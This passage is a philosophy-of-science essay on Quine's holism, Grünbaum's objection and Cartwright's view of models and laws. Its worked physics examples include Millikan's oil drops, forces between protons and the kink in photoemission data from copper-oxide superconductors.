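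Quine also uses conservatism to explain why mathematics seems necessary. Every branch of science uses mathematics, so a change in arithmetic would disrupt them all. Scientists therefore protect it by revising something else, and Quine suggests that mathematical necessity is nothing more than this unstated policy. Severo supports him with the case of the mathematician Ferdinand Möbius, who in 1827 rejected spaces of more than three dimensions because they "cannot be thought". String theorists now use such spaces routinely. The case shows that a feeling of impossibility can mislead even experts, but not that an observation could refute arithmetic. Severo also mentions the introduction of negative numbers, but accepting them added to arithmetic without requiring mathematicians to give up 7 + 5 = 12.

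Quine's maxims for revising beliefs, such as simplicity and conservatism, can conflict. General relativity was a drastic change, so conservatism counted against it, but it accounted for more than Newton's theory did. Verhaegh quotes Quine's later admission that nobody knows how to measure simplicity or conservatism, or how to weigh one against the other, so there is "no hope of a mechanical procedure". The maxims guide the choice of what to revise, as Duhem's good sense was meant to, and in more detail, so Gillies's complaint that Quine has no theory of good sense is slightly unfair. But they leave a similar gap, because two scientists can accept all the maxims and still disagree about what to revise.

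It is also unclear why following the maxims should lead to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia reads Quine as describing a psychological tendency to prefer small changes. But Quine says that the considerations guiding revision are pragmatic "where rational", which suggests that he was also recommending them. His standard is success in predicting experience. He believes in physical objects and not in Homer's gods, but says that people posited both to make sense of experience, and that physical objects have worked better. By this standard, a small revision is good if the revised web still predicts well, and a small revision does not guarantee that.

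### Grünbaum's objection

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued in 1960, and again in *The falsifiability of theories* (1962), that Quine's "come what may" claim was either false or empty.

Suppose that H and A together entail O, but experimenters observe a contrary result, O′. Someone can keep H by giving up A, but Grünbaum thought that this was not enough to save H. A hypothesis that still has a place in science should help to explain what actually happened. He therefore took the thesis to be:

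For every H and every O′, there is a non-trivial A′ such that H & A′ ⊨ O′.

This is easy to prove if we leave out the word "non-trivial". Let A′ be "if H, then O′". Then H and A′ entail O′, whatever H and O′ are. For example, Verhaegh borrows from Grünbaum the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans. Suppose people drink it and stay well. The new auxiliary is "if ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic, then people who drink it stay well". This auxiliary is also true, because in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its second part is true.

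But the only reason to believe it is that the drinkers did stay well. It does not explain how a poison left them unharmed, and it predicts nothing new. The same method would save the opposite hypothesis, using the assumption "if buttermilk is not highly toxic, then people who drink it stay well." Because the method can save any hypothesis and its negation, it supports neither.

Grünbaum himself uses the buttermilk example to illustrate another trivial way to keep a sentence true, which is to change what its words mean. If people start using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic, the sentence "ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic" becomes true, but it no longer expresses the original claim.

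Once trivial auxiliaries are excluded, nothing guarantees that a suitable A′ exists. A failed prediction shows only that if H is true, then A is false, and the statement that A is false seldom entails anything as definite as O′. In the kitchen example, "the air pressure is not normal" does not entail that the thermometer will read 97 °C. "The kitchen is 914 metres above sea level" does entail this, given the other assumptions, but a map may show that the kitchen is on the coast. Grünbaum concluded, in a passage that Ariew quotes, that logic cannot guarantee that the observed result will follow from H and some non-trivial revision of A, so someone has to find such a revision in each case.

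In one of Duhem's examples, Wiener's experiment, Poincaré found a non-trivial A′, namely that the plate responds to potential energy. But Duhem gave no non-trivial A′ that would save the emission theory after Foucault's experiment.

Whether a defender of H can always find a non-trivial A′ depends on what "non-trivial" means. If it excludes only the two tricks just described, the defender can always invent something, such as an undetectable spirit that lowers thermometer readings by three degrees. If A′ must also fit the rest of what we know, or pass some test of its own, there is no guarantee that a suitable A′ exists. Only this stricter version of the claim would give scientists a serious reason to think they can always keep H, and nobody has proved it.

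Verhaegh presents the objection as making a stronger claim, that if no suitable A′ exists, the physicist can tell by logic alone that H must be rejected. That does not follow, because H could still be true and A false, with O′ left unexplained. Scientists often put up with unexplained results for years.

### A counterexample from geometry

Grünbaum also tried to describe an actual case in which a hypothesis cannot be saved. He took it from the debate over whether experiments can test the geometry of space, where he argued against Einstein.

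In Euclidean geometry, the circumference of a circle divided by its diameter is π, about 3.1416. Someone could test whether space is Euclidean by measuring a large circle with rods. But this works only if the rods keep the same length as they move, and heat, for instance, makes them longer. To a first approximation:

L = L₀(1 + αt)

where L₀ is the rod's length at 0 °C, *t* is its temperature in degrees Celsius, and α is a number that depends on the material. Correcting for such distortions requires laws of physics, and those laws refer to lengths and volumes, so they already assume some geometry. Einstein argued that experiments therefore test geometry and physics only together. In *Critique of Einstein's philosophy of geometry* (1973), Grünbaum treats this as a geometrical version of Duhem's view.

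Grünbaum answers that people can detect distortions without assuming a geometry, because influences such as heating affect different materials differently. Steel expands by about 0.000012 of its length per degree Celsius, and aluminium by about 0.000023. Suppose that space is Euclidean, but the rods along the diameter are at 100 °C while those around the rim are at 0 °C. The hot steel rods are 0.12 percent too long, so fewer of them fit along the diameter, and the measured ratio of circumference to diameter is about 3.1454. With aluminium rods it is about 3.1488. The disagreement between the two ratios shows that something is distorting the rods.

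Now suppose that rods of every material match in length wherever they are moved, and the measured ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is still not π. Nobody can then save Euclidean geometry by blaming heat or any other influence that distorts different materials differently, because the auxiliary assumption that the rods are undistorted has passed a separate test.

A defender of Euclid could still propose a force that stretches all materials by the same amount. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called such forces "universal". No comparison of rods at the same place could reveal one. But for Grünbaum, proposing such a force only changes the standard for calling two distant rods equal in length. It preserves the sentence "space is Euclidean" by changing its meaning, much as redefining "buttermilk" preserved the claim that buttermilk is toxic.

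Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, argues that the counterexample fails even if one claims very little for it. One weakness is that the rods' agreement is evidence, but not proof, that nothing is distorting them. Experimenters can try only some materials, and several influences could happen to balance. To conclude that space is not Euclidean, they have to assume that rods which agree are undistorted, which is another auxiliary. Grünbaum's case does show that experimenters can have strong grounds for an auxiliary that do not depend on the hypothesis under test, H. It may then be quite unreasonable to keep H, but the failed prediction still does not refute it by logic alone.

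Even where heat does distort the rods, the circularity that worried Einstein need not stop the inquiry. Experimenters could calculate the corrections using Euclidean geometry, measure the circle, recalculate the corrections using the geometry they found, and repeat until the answer stopped changing. Makers of thermometers gradually escaped a similar circularity. But nothing guarantees that the answers will converge, or that they would converge on the same geometry from every starting point.

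Grünbaum also aimed his objection at Duhem. Ariew thinks this was a mistake, and so does Joy (1979) in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*. As they read him, Duhem never claimed that people can always save a hypothesis. Quine is the more natural target, because his phrase "come what may" suggests that they can.

### Quine's reply and his later view

Quine conceded almost immediately. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, later published as *A Comment on Grünbaum's Claim* (1976), he said he found the objection persuasive and that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". He had needed it only to argue against certain views about meaning, such as the view that each sentence has its own empirical content. He did not object to saving a law by changing the meaning of its words, because he doubted that anyone could separate questions of meaning from questions of fact.

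This reply weakens Quine's case against the analytic–synthetic distinction. Verhaegh quotes a complaint by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who use as their example the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Anyone can go on saying "burning is the liberation of phlogiston" if the sentence comes to mean that Greycat has whiskers, but they are then saying nothing about chemistry. A follower of Carnap would say that such people have changed the meaning and given up the belief. If Quine answers that there is no real difference between changing a meaning and giving up a belief, he assumes what he was trying to prove. So the claim that any statement can be kept come what may does little to undermine the distinction. His case has to rest on the difficulty of defining synonymy and on the weaker point that most statements have no observable consequences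 by themselves, neither of which is affected by Grünbaum's objection.

In the early 1990s Quine stated his claim more exactly: "Inactivating the false implication is all that is at stake." Severo explains that if H and A entail O, and O is false, Quine requires only that there be more than one way to revise them so that they no longer entail O. The revised group need not entail O′. In the kitchen example, it is enough to stop assuming that the air pressure is normal. The remaining assumptions no longer predict a reading of 100 °C, so they no longer conflict with the thermometer. Quine accepted that scientists might or might not go on to discover why it reads 97 °C.

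He also became more cautious about the size of the group. In 1951 he had written that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". By 1991 he called this "needlessly strong" and spoke instead of chunks of science, each just large enough to imply something observable. Some statements, such as "When the sun rises, the birds sing", have observable consequences by themselves.

Quine also thought that the members of a chunk differ in standing. He wrote in 1975 that scientists have a strong presumption in favour of observation reports, and he thought this makes science empirical. They do occasionally reject a report, if it conflicts with a well-supported theory and they have tried and failed to repeat the experiment.

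Verhaegh argues that Quine changed only the emphasis of his early holism, though many commentators think he abandoned it. Quine's texts support Verhaegh on the question of how many statements are tested together. In 1975 Quine still thought the claim that science is tested as a whole was defensible "in a legalistic way", but he now said that little was gained by making it. The change matters a good deal to anyone trying to explain a failed prediction, because nobody can search the whole of science for a mistake, but people can list the assumptions behind a particular prediction and check the doubtful ones. The later view also avoids Gillies's objection that astronomers who study Uranus assume nothing about bees.

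Logic and arithmetic remain in nearly every chunk, so in principle every failed prediction bears on them. In practice, scientists put only a few statements at risk at a time. Quine thought even the distinction between the hypothesis under test and its auxiliaries depends on the scientist's interests. He wrote that an experimenter regards an experiment as a test of the new hypothesis "only because this was the sentence he was wondering about" and was prepared to reject.

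## Cartwright on the models between laws and predictions

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argues that physicists need a model of the particular system, as well as facts about the starting conditions and the instruments, to derive a prediction from a law. The model describes the system in a form to which the theory's equations can be applied. If she is right, any of Quine's testable chunks of science that includes a law of physics must also include such a model. A failed prediction then raises the question of whether the equations apply to the system at all, which Duhem's schema leaves out.

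### From a plain description to a prediction

In Cartwright's account, a physicist begins with an "unprepared" description, which contains anything that seems relevant, in any vocabulary. The physicist then writes a "prepared" description, which presents the system as something the theory has equations for. Using bridge principles, which are rules that link a theory to kinds of concrete system, the physicist matches the prepared description to particular equations, solves them, usually with approximations, and corrects the answer.

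The American physicist Robert Millikan went through such stages when he used oil drops to measure the electron's charge. In her chapter *Theory + Experiment Do Not a Science Make*, Cartwright stresses that Millikan argued that a calculation from his voltmeter gave the charge, rather than simply declaring it. He supported the claim with a theoretical model, and with a detailed description of his materials to show that they could fill the roles the model required.

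In plain terms, someone sprays oil between two horizontal metal plates and watches one drop sink through the air. A battery connected to the plates then produces an electric force that holds the drop up. In the prepared description, the drop is a rigid sphere, the air is a continuous fluid and the electric field is the same everywhere between the plates. None of this is quite true, since the drop is liquid, air consists of molecules and the plates have edges. But it allows the physicist to use George Stokes's formula for the drag on a slowly moving sphere. When the drop sinks at a steady speed v, the drag balances its weight (less the small buoyancy of the air):

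6πηav = (4/3)πa³(ρ − ρ₀)g

Here η is the viscosity of air, *a* is the drop's radius, ρ and ρ₀ are the densities of oil and air, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The speed therefore gives the radius, and the radius gives the weight. If a voltage V across plates a distance *d* apart holds the drop still, its charge q follows from

qV/d = (4/3)πa³(ρ − ρ₀)g

Suppose an oil drop sinks a tenth of a millimetre per second, and 580 volts across plates 16 millimetres apart hold it still. Using ordinary values for the properties of oil and air, its charge comes out as 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. An electron's charge is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so the drop seems to carry the charge of 5.7 electrons. That would count against the hypothesis that charge comes in whole units.

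The error comes from treating air as continuous. A drop this small slips between the molecules to some extent, so the drag is weaker than Stokes's formula implies. Millikan divided the drag by 1 + b/(pa), where *p* is the air pressure and *b* is a constant. This correction lowers the charge in the example to 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the charge of five electrons. The molecular theory of gases suggested the form of the correction, but Millikan had to find *b* from the drops. The correction could still be tested, because a single value of *b* had to give the same unit of charge for drops of many sizes at many pressures.

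Millikan's published value for the electron's charge was about 0.6 percent too low, mainly because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air. This figure was an ordinary false auxiliary assumption, and correcting it removed the error. Millikan also assumed that air is continuous, but he knew this was false when he adopted it.

### The simulacrum account of explanation

Hempel and others held that scientists explain an event by deriving it from laws and statements of the circumstances. Cartwright replaces this with her simulacrum account. A simulacrum has the appearance of a thing without its substance. On her account, scientists explain a phenomenon by building a model that fits it into the framework of a theory, then deriving from the model something resembling the laws that the phenomenon really obeys. The theory's laws are true of the objects in the model, which only resemble the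 real ones.

The account relies on a distinction between phenomenological and fundamental laws. Phenomenological laws describe in detail how particular kinds of thing behave, and Cartwright thinks many of them are true. Fundamental laws are simple and general enough to explain many different things, but she thinks they are false as descriptions. Needham (1991), in *Duhem and Cartwright on the Truth of Laws*, illustrates the first kind with van der Waals's equation for gases, which contains two constants that differ from gas to gas. By the simpler ideal gas law, a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin has a pressure of 24.9 bar. Van der Waals's equation gives about 22.4 bar, which is much closer to the actual pressure, but it does so using constants for carbon dioxide that don't apply to helium.

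Fundamental theories come with few bridge principles. To apply Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, physicists need a mathematical expression for the system's energy, called a Hamiltonian. Quantum mechanics has no general rule for writing one down. Physicists know the right Hamiltonians for a small number of cases, such as a particle on a spring or an electron near a charged nucleus, and treat other systems as versions of these. Chemists, for example, often calculate the behaviour of an atom's outermost electron as if it were alone, and treat the other electrons as shielding it from part of the nuclear charge. Needham points out that they are then assuming much of what the theory was supposed to let them derive.

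A small stock of models lets physicists treat very different things by the same methods, which is much of what makes a theory explanatory. But a real system has to resemble one of these models before physicists can derive anything about it from the theory. Needham, who shares Cartwright's view of explanation but not her conclusion about truth, argues that philosophers should not judge science by whether physicists can solve the full equations without such shortcuts, an ideal that hardly any scientist has ever met.

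### The force between two protons

Cartwright's best-known argument that fundamental laws are false concerns cases where two causes act together. According to Newton's law of gravity, read literally, any two bodies attract each other with the force Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

Two protons a ten-millionth of a millimetre apart each have a mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms, so by the law of gravity they should attract each other with a force of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ newtons. But both are also positively charged, and by Coulomb's law they repel each other with a force of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ newtons, about 10³⁶ times as much. The force that actually occurs is a repulsion, so the law of gravity, read literally, is wrong even about the direction.

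Coulomb's law is also false on this reading, though for the protons the error is far too small to measure. Both laws fail badly for two one-kilogram spheres a metre apart, each carrying a charge of 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ coulombs. Gravity alone would pull the spheres together with a force of 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, and their charges alone would push them apart with the same force. The total force is therefore zero, which is not the value either law gives.

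Adding "if no other force acts" to the law of gravity makes it true, but the law then no longer applies to protons or to anything else on which several forces act, and those are the cases physicists want to explain. A more natural reply is that the law describes only the gravitational part of the force, which is present between the protons but far smaller than the electrical part.

In 1983 Cartwright denied that component forces exist. She held that physicists add numbers representing them, but only the total force is real. She later tried to describe what each cause adds, calling it an "influence", a "contribution" and then an "exercising". *Theoretical practices that work* gives up all three words because they make what each cause adds sound as real as a stone in a wall. She doubts this even for forces, and more so elsewhere. When a 6-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor are connected one after the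 other to an 18-volt battery, their combined resistance is 9 ohms and the current is 2 amperes. When they are connected side by side, their combined resistance is 2 ohms and the total current is 9 amperes. It is hard to name one thing that the 6-ohm resistor contributes in both circuits.

For forces, the natural reply to Cartwright is stronger than she allows. If someone removes the charge from the two spheres, they begin to attract each other with exactly the force that Newton's law gives. Cartwright accepts local claims like this. She agrees that adding a charge in a particular setting will exert an additional force on a nearby charge, of the size given by Coulomb's law, unless something interferes, such as a metal cage that blocks the electric field. But she rejects the step from many such local truths to a single statement about all charges everywhere.

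### Why equations do not make good universal claims

An equation by itself is not a claim about the world. *Theory + Experiment Do Not a Science Make* points out that F = ma is just as true of rectangles, if F is the area and *m* and *a* are the lengths of the sides. Physicists usually turn an equation into a claim by saying it holds for all systems. Cartwright gives three reasons why these claims are false or unsupported.

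The law of gravity and Coulomb's law each describe only one component of the force on a body, so neither gives the total force when both components matter. In many other cases, physicists have to amend an equation before it describes what happens, as Millikan did with Stokes's formula. In a great many cases, nobody can get the equations to fit the measured values at all.

Cartwright's example of the carbon atom combines corrections with components. Textbooks first calculate three energy levels for the atom's lowest arrangement of electrons, using only the electrical forces. They then add terms for the electrons' spin, which split one of the levels into three, making five in all. The electrical calculation is indispensable, but no real carbon atom has only the three levels it gives. Her best account in 1983 was that the electrical forces would produce three levels if they acted alone.

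### The banknote in the square

Cartwright's example of a case that the equations do not fit is a thousand-mark banknote blown about a public square, which she borrows from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. The philosopher of physics Carl Hoefer retells her argument in *For Fundamentalism* in order to oppose it. In his version, a compact ball dropped in a vacuum obeys Newton's second law, F = ma, with gravity supplying the force. The banknote flutters and lands a long way off. Nobody concludes that the second law is false, because the wind must have pushed the note. Cartwright asks which part of physics supplies the force of the wind on a floppy piece of paper.

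Suppose the note has a mass of one gram, so that it weighs 0.0098 newtons, and accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared. By the second law, the total force on it is 0.002 newtons upwards, so the wind must be pushing it up with 0.0118 newtons. If the note had instead accelerated downwards at 3 metres per second squared, the upward push would have been 0.0068 newtons. Whatever the note does, we can calculate a wind force that makes its motion fit the law, much as "if H, then O′" could save any hypothesis in Grünbaum's discussion.

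Physics offers more help with the wind than the example suggests, because the force can be measured independently of the fall. An engineer could fix the banknote in a wind tunnel, measure the force on it at many angles and wind speeds, and use the results to predict a fall. But the prediction would be rough, because a loose note bends and spins in gusts that nobody has recorded. Claiming that the second law holds exactly for the note would still require extrapolation.

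Cartwright says that when equations fail to fit a case, someone who takes them to be universal will conclude that a factor missing from the equations is present, and that they would hold if they included it. She calls this a bold conjecture because it asserts that the factor exists without identifying it. Her alternative is that "the equations just don't fit those cases".

This differs from blaming a false premise. When a cook's thermometer reads 97 °C in boiling water because the kitchen is high above the sea, the assumption about air pressure was false, and the right pressure yields the right prediction. Anyone who posits an unrepresented factor likewise thinks that some list of true premises, including the law, entails what happened, and that scientists should look for the missing premise. On Cartwright's alternative, there may be no such list, and scientists would then do better to use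 another theory or to build a prototype and see what it does.

A logician could fit Cartwright's alternative into Duhem's schema by adding the auxiliary "these equations apply to this system" and blaming it when a prediction fails. The logic would be correct, but replacing this auxiliary with its negation yields no new prediction. Blaming the auxiliary is also dangerous, because if physicists may exclude every case where a law's predictions fail, no result can count against the law.

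Cartwright therefore needs a boundary for the theory that does not depend on where it fails. In a reply to Hoefer, she proposes that the theory holds, roughly, wherever its own concepts can correctly describe all the features relevant to the behaviour in question. If Newton's laws failed for two heavy balls in a vacuum, the failure would then count against them, because nothing relevant seems to lie outside the theory. In *Theoretical practices that work*, however, she drops this criterion as too restrictive, since physicists often use equations successfully where the theory cannot represent everything that matters. That seems true, but it leaves her without a general way to tell a law that has failed from a law that does not apply.

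### Correcting an idealisation

The Irish philosopher of science Ernan McMullin drew a more optimistic lesson from simplified models in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). Galileo ignored air resistance when he studied falling bodies, and later physicists included it. McMullin argued that if a theory is roughly true, physicists should be able to work out from the theory itself how to correct its models, and the corrected models should predict better. When that happens, the falsehoods in the first model are no reason to doubt the theory, and the successful corrections are evidence for it.

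The model of the atom that Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 fits this description. At first Bohr treated the nucleus as so heavy that it did not move at all. The light from helium atoms that have lost one electron should then have exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding light from hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr answered that a nucleus does move slightly, and that hydrogen's moves more because it is lighter. With *m* for the mass of the electron and M for the mass of each nucleus, the ratio becomes

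4 × (1 + m/M_H) / (1 + m/M_He) ≈ 4.0016

Bohr did not have to adjust any constant to get this result. Ordinary mechanics already implied that the nucleus would move, and physicists knew the masses.

Cartwright's answer is that many corrections are not like this. In *The Tool Box of Science* (1995), she, Towfic Shomar and Mauricio Suárez examined the model of superconductors that the brothers Fritz and Heinz London published in 1935. A superconductor has no electrical resistance. From that fact and standard electromagnetic theory, it follows that

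∇ × (Λj) + B

cannot change over time inside the metal. Here *j* is the electric current, B is the magnetic field, Λ is a constant for the material, and ∇ × measures how much the current circulates. If a magnetic field is present before the metal becomes superconducting, it should therefore stay trapped inside. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld had found that the metal expels the field instead. The Londons responded by setting the whole expression equal to zero. They took this step because of the experiment, and electromagnetic theory did not require it.

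Cartwright and her co-authors concluded that a theory is one tool among several for building models, along with experimental results, mathematical techniques and practical knowledge. *Models as Mediators* (1999), a collection edited by Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, develops the related idea that models are partly independent of both theory and data, so scientists can use them to connect the two. Cartwright contributed a chapter on the quantum theory of superconductivity that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957. That theory accounts for the Londons' equation, which supports McMullin's view, although it came 22 years after the equation and from a different part of physics. Cartwright argues that the theory's Hamiltonian is itself assembled from stock models.

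McMullin and Cartwright can agree on much of this, because McMullin's argument requires only that some corrections follow from theory, as Bohr's did, and Cartwright's requires only that some do not. For testing, the source of a correction matters more than how common each kind is. A correction that the theory already required gives physicists a reason to keep the theory, but one that they took from the failed experiment must be supported by further results, as Millikan's constant was.

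### The dappled world

In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright extended these arguments from models to nature. She suggests that laws may hold in patches, with no single set of laws covering everything. In *Against 'The System'*, she uses the planets to show how such a world could still contain very precise regularities. Astronomers describe the planets as a set of masses, each with a capacity, or stable power, to attract the others, in a fixed arrangement that nothing outside disturbs. A mass M has the capacity to make another body accelerate towards it at GM/r². Regular orbits result because the arrangement stays the same and hardly anything interferes.

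Most arrangements are less well protected. Cartwright describes dropping the back of an earring between two floorboards and sending her daughter for a magnet, which "may just lift it". They have good reason to expect that it might, because magnets attract metal objects, but they have no model of that magnet, that scrap of metal and that crack, and they use no exact law. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she tells a similar story about a pin and says that such successes support the crude claim that magnets attract pins, but they do not show that an exact law covers the case.

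Cartwright bases her case for limiting the scope of physical laws on induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. She argues that the great successes of physics all come from systems that someone chose or built to fit the theory's models, such as lasers or the satellite Gravity Probe B. If all the successes lie within a recognisable boundary, and there is reason to think the boundary matters, scientists should not extend their conclusions beyond it without a strong reason. In an interview, she called going further "a kind of leap of faith".

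The interviewer objected that the boundary keeps moving, since physicists can treat far more now than in the seventeenth century. Cartwright agreed, but said that they had done it largely by inventing new theories, such as electromagnetism. Newton's followers had tried to apply his mechanics to medicine and electricity, but those efforts did not show that his laws cover everything.

Cartwright does not claim to have proved that the world is a patchwork. *Against 'The System'* allows that one consistent theory might apply everywhere, and says only that the evidence for this is too weak to rely on. *Theoretical practices that work* goes further and proposes that nature produces events much as physicists calculate them, piecemeal and with no firmer rules. This proposal is hard to interpret, since an atom does not have to calculate anything. It is easier to accept her reasoning that scientists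 succeed with loose and varied methods, and that this success is not by itself evidence for a tight underlying system of laws.

### Hoefer and the hydrogen atom

Hoefer thinks that physicists already have good evidence for universal laws, and his main example is hydrogen. A hydrogen atom consists of one proton and one electron. When physicists solve Schrödinger's equation for the pair, they find that the electron can have only certain energies:

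Eₙ = −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

An electron that drops from n = 3 to n = 2 loses 1.89 electronvolts, which it gives off as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Hydrogen does emit red light of that wavelength. Hoefer stresses that the result comes solely from solving the equation, without a model assembled from intuition and causal knowledge. He describes the calculation as exact and realistic, unlike almost every other application of quantum mechanics.

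He also thinks that capacities cannot explain why atoms are stable. The only relevant capacity that anyone can specify independently is that of opposite charges to attract, which suggests that the electron should fall into the proton. Adding a capacity to form stable atoms would only restate the fact to be explained.

The exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for hydrogen is a serious difficulty for Cartwright, because it goes against her idea that laws are summaries of what capacities do in favourable conditions. But the equation in this form leaves out relativity and the electron's spin, so even hydrogen has a prepared description. A good spectrometer shows that hydrogen's red line is a close group of lines, with the two brightest about a hundredth of a nanometre apart, and physicists need correction terms to account for the splitting.

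Hoefer's other main argument is that matter is the same everywhere. A hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument is much like one in a living room, so if a mathematical law governs the first, the simplest hypothesis is that it governs the second. Anyone who doubts this until someone produces a quantum model of, say, the fuel exploding in a car engine is demanding that physicists reduce everything to particles. Hoefer thinks that believers in universal laws need not promise such a reduction. Complex systems may obey the same law as hydrogen even if nobody can ever do the calculation. He says that accepting the law only for the cases that physicists have modelled comes close to refusing to make inductions at all.

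Cartwright replies that hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences. Schrödinger's equation holds for an atom in a living room only if the Hamiltonian can represent everything there that affects the atom. Physicists have shown that the Hamiltonian can represent some influences, and Hoefer infers that it can represent them all. Cartwright adds that physics concepts give precise predictions because physicists apply them under strict rules, but those rules may limit how widely the concepts apply.

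Hoefer seems to have the stronger argument about the hydrogen atom in a living room, since it is affected mostly by other atoms, fields and light, and physicists have good quantum treatments of each. The case is less clear for an engine or a banknote. Hoefer also concedes that he does not think quantum mechanics or general relativity is true everywhere, and he expects better theories to replace both. The universal laws he believes in are those of a future physics, and he grants that if physics were already complete, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate one. His position defends universal laws in general, but it does little to help a scientist decide whether a present-day equation applies to a particular system.

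### Whether Duhem would have agreed

Cartwright presented her view of explanation as a development of Duhem's. On her reading, Duhem thought that theoretical laws organise what physicists know and can do this well without being true. Needham argues that Duhem was a moderate realist who took the meaningful statements of a successful theory to be true.

Needham bases his interpretation on what Duhem says about approximation. By the law of multiple proportions, when two elements form more than one compound, the masses of one that combine with a fixed mass of the other are in whole-number ratios. Twelve grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 32 in carbon dioxide, a ratio of 1 to 2. As pure mathematics, the law excludes no measurement, because some ratio of whole numbers comes as close as one likes to any measured ratio. A ratio of 1.414, for example, is 707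 to 500. Duhem concluded that the law has physical meaning, and can be true or false, only if chemists read it as holding to within the accuracy of their measurements. On Needham's interpretation, Duhem sees approximation as part of what a physical law means, and so not as a reason to call the law a lie.

Needham also questions Cartwright's division between laws that describe and laws that explain. Duhem's model of a good theory was thermodynamics, which makes no assumptions about atoms. It can nevertheless explain why a gas needs more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume. The difference between the two amounts is

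C_P − C_V = TVα²/β

where T is the temperature, V the volume, α the rate at which the gas expands when heated and β its compressibility. All the quantities on the right are positive, so the difference is too. For one mole of an ideal gas, α is 1/T and β is 1/P, and the formula reduces to PV/T, which is 8.3 joules per degree. Needham sees no reason to deny that this is an explanation, even though it mentions only large-scale properties.

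These arguments make it doubtful that Duhem held Cartwright's view, but they do not answer her argument about forces. The law of gravity gets the force between two protons wrong by a factor of 10³⁶ and gives the wrong direction, and approximation cannot account for these errors. Needham suggests that the law attributes a power to bodies, or states what the force would be if gravity acted alone, rather than reporting the force that occurs. Either statement may be true of the protons. Cartwright's arguments would then show that fundamental laws are not regularities, but the laws could still be true.

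Cartwright moved partly towards this view when she began writing about capacities, but *Theoretical practices that work* gives a reason not to rely on the "if it acted alone" version. Physicists can imagine two masses with no other force present, but nobody can say what a resistor would do outside a circuit, or what price supply would set without demand. Even for gravity, knowing what would happen if it acted alone is not enough to predict what two protons will do. A physicist has to add the other forces and a rule for combining them, and that rule is another auxiliary assumption in the test.

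## Cartwright on what makes a fact evidence

Duhem showed that auxiliary assumptions affect what a failed prediction refutes. In *A Question of Nonsense*, Cartwright (2014) says that this point "can be turned upside down", because auxiliary assumptions also affect whether a fact is evidence. She takes an example from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Out of the Cave* (2006), a study of research on the Dead Sea Scrolls. The scrolls were found about two kilometres from the ruins of Qumran. If a Jewish sect called the Essenes lived at Qumran, the short distance is a reason to think that the scrolls were theirs, but if Qumran was a military fortress, the distance has no bearing on whether they were.

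### The kink in the photoelectron data

Cartwright (2020), in *Why Trust Science?*, illustrates the claim with a dispute about superconductors. In ordinary superconductors, electrons are bound into pairs by phonons, the units of vibration in the crystal. In the 1980s physicists discovered copper oxides that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and they disagreed about whether phonons or a magnetic excitation binds the electrons in these materials.

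Both camps turned to photoemission experiments, in which light knocks electrons out of a crystal. Physicists measure the energies and directions of these electrons to plot how their energy depended on their momentum inside the crystal. In the copper oxides the curve has a bend, or "kink", at 50 to 80 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Gromko, Fedorov and colleagues explain in *Mass-renormalized electronic excitations at (π, 0) in the superconducting state of Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8+δ* that electrons interacting with a vibration or a magnetic excitation behave as if they were heavier, but only up to roughly the energy of that excitation. The energy at which the kink appears is therefore a clue to what the electrons are interacting with.

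According to Cartwright, both camps accepted the data. She dates the data to 2002, although physicists had reported the kink by 2000. The camps made very different background assumptions, so each claimed that the kink supported its own theory and was incompatible with the other's. Her source, Di Bucchianico's thesis *Modelling high temperature superconductivity* (2009), also attributes the disagreement to the camps' ambiguous standards of evidence.

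Some of these assumptions are easy to find in the physicists' papers. In *Strong Electron-Phonon coupling in High Temperature Superconductors*, Lanzara, Bogdanov and colleagues (2001) considered three possible causes of the kink: phonons, a magnetic excitation at 41 meV, and the energy gap that opens when a material becomes superconducting. They found similar kinks in three families of copper oxide whose gaps differed widely, which counted against the gap as the cause. In one family the magnetic excitation did not seem to exist. They also saw the kink in a sample at six times its superconducting transition temperature, although the magnetic excitation appears in such samples only below the transition. They concluded that phonons were "the only surviving candidate".

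This argument requires that no fourth cause exists, the assumption that made Duhem doubt crucial experiments. It also requires that the magnetic excitation is absent wherever experimenters fail to detect it. *Dominant mode in the cuprates*, a reply from the other side, rejects the second assumption, arguing that the excitation, or something equivalent, is present at all temperatures, even though experimenters usually do not see it above the superconducting transition.

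Gromko's group then looked at electrons with a different momentum, in the region where pairing is strongest. They found a stronger kink near 40 meV, which appeared only when the material was superconducting. Phonons do not vanish when a material stops superconducting, so the group attributed this kink to the magnetic excitation. They acknowledged that phonons might still cause the kink that Lanzara's group had studied.

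The dispute was therefore more complicated than in Cartwright's account, since some of the magnetic camp's evidence came from a different kink. Lanzara and colleagues also disputed some of the data, because they thought an extra periodic structure in the crystal had confused another team's measurements. But Cartwright's main point still holds, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the kink that both accepted.

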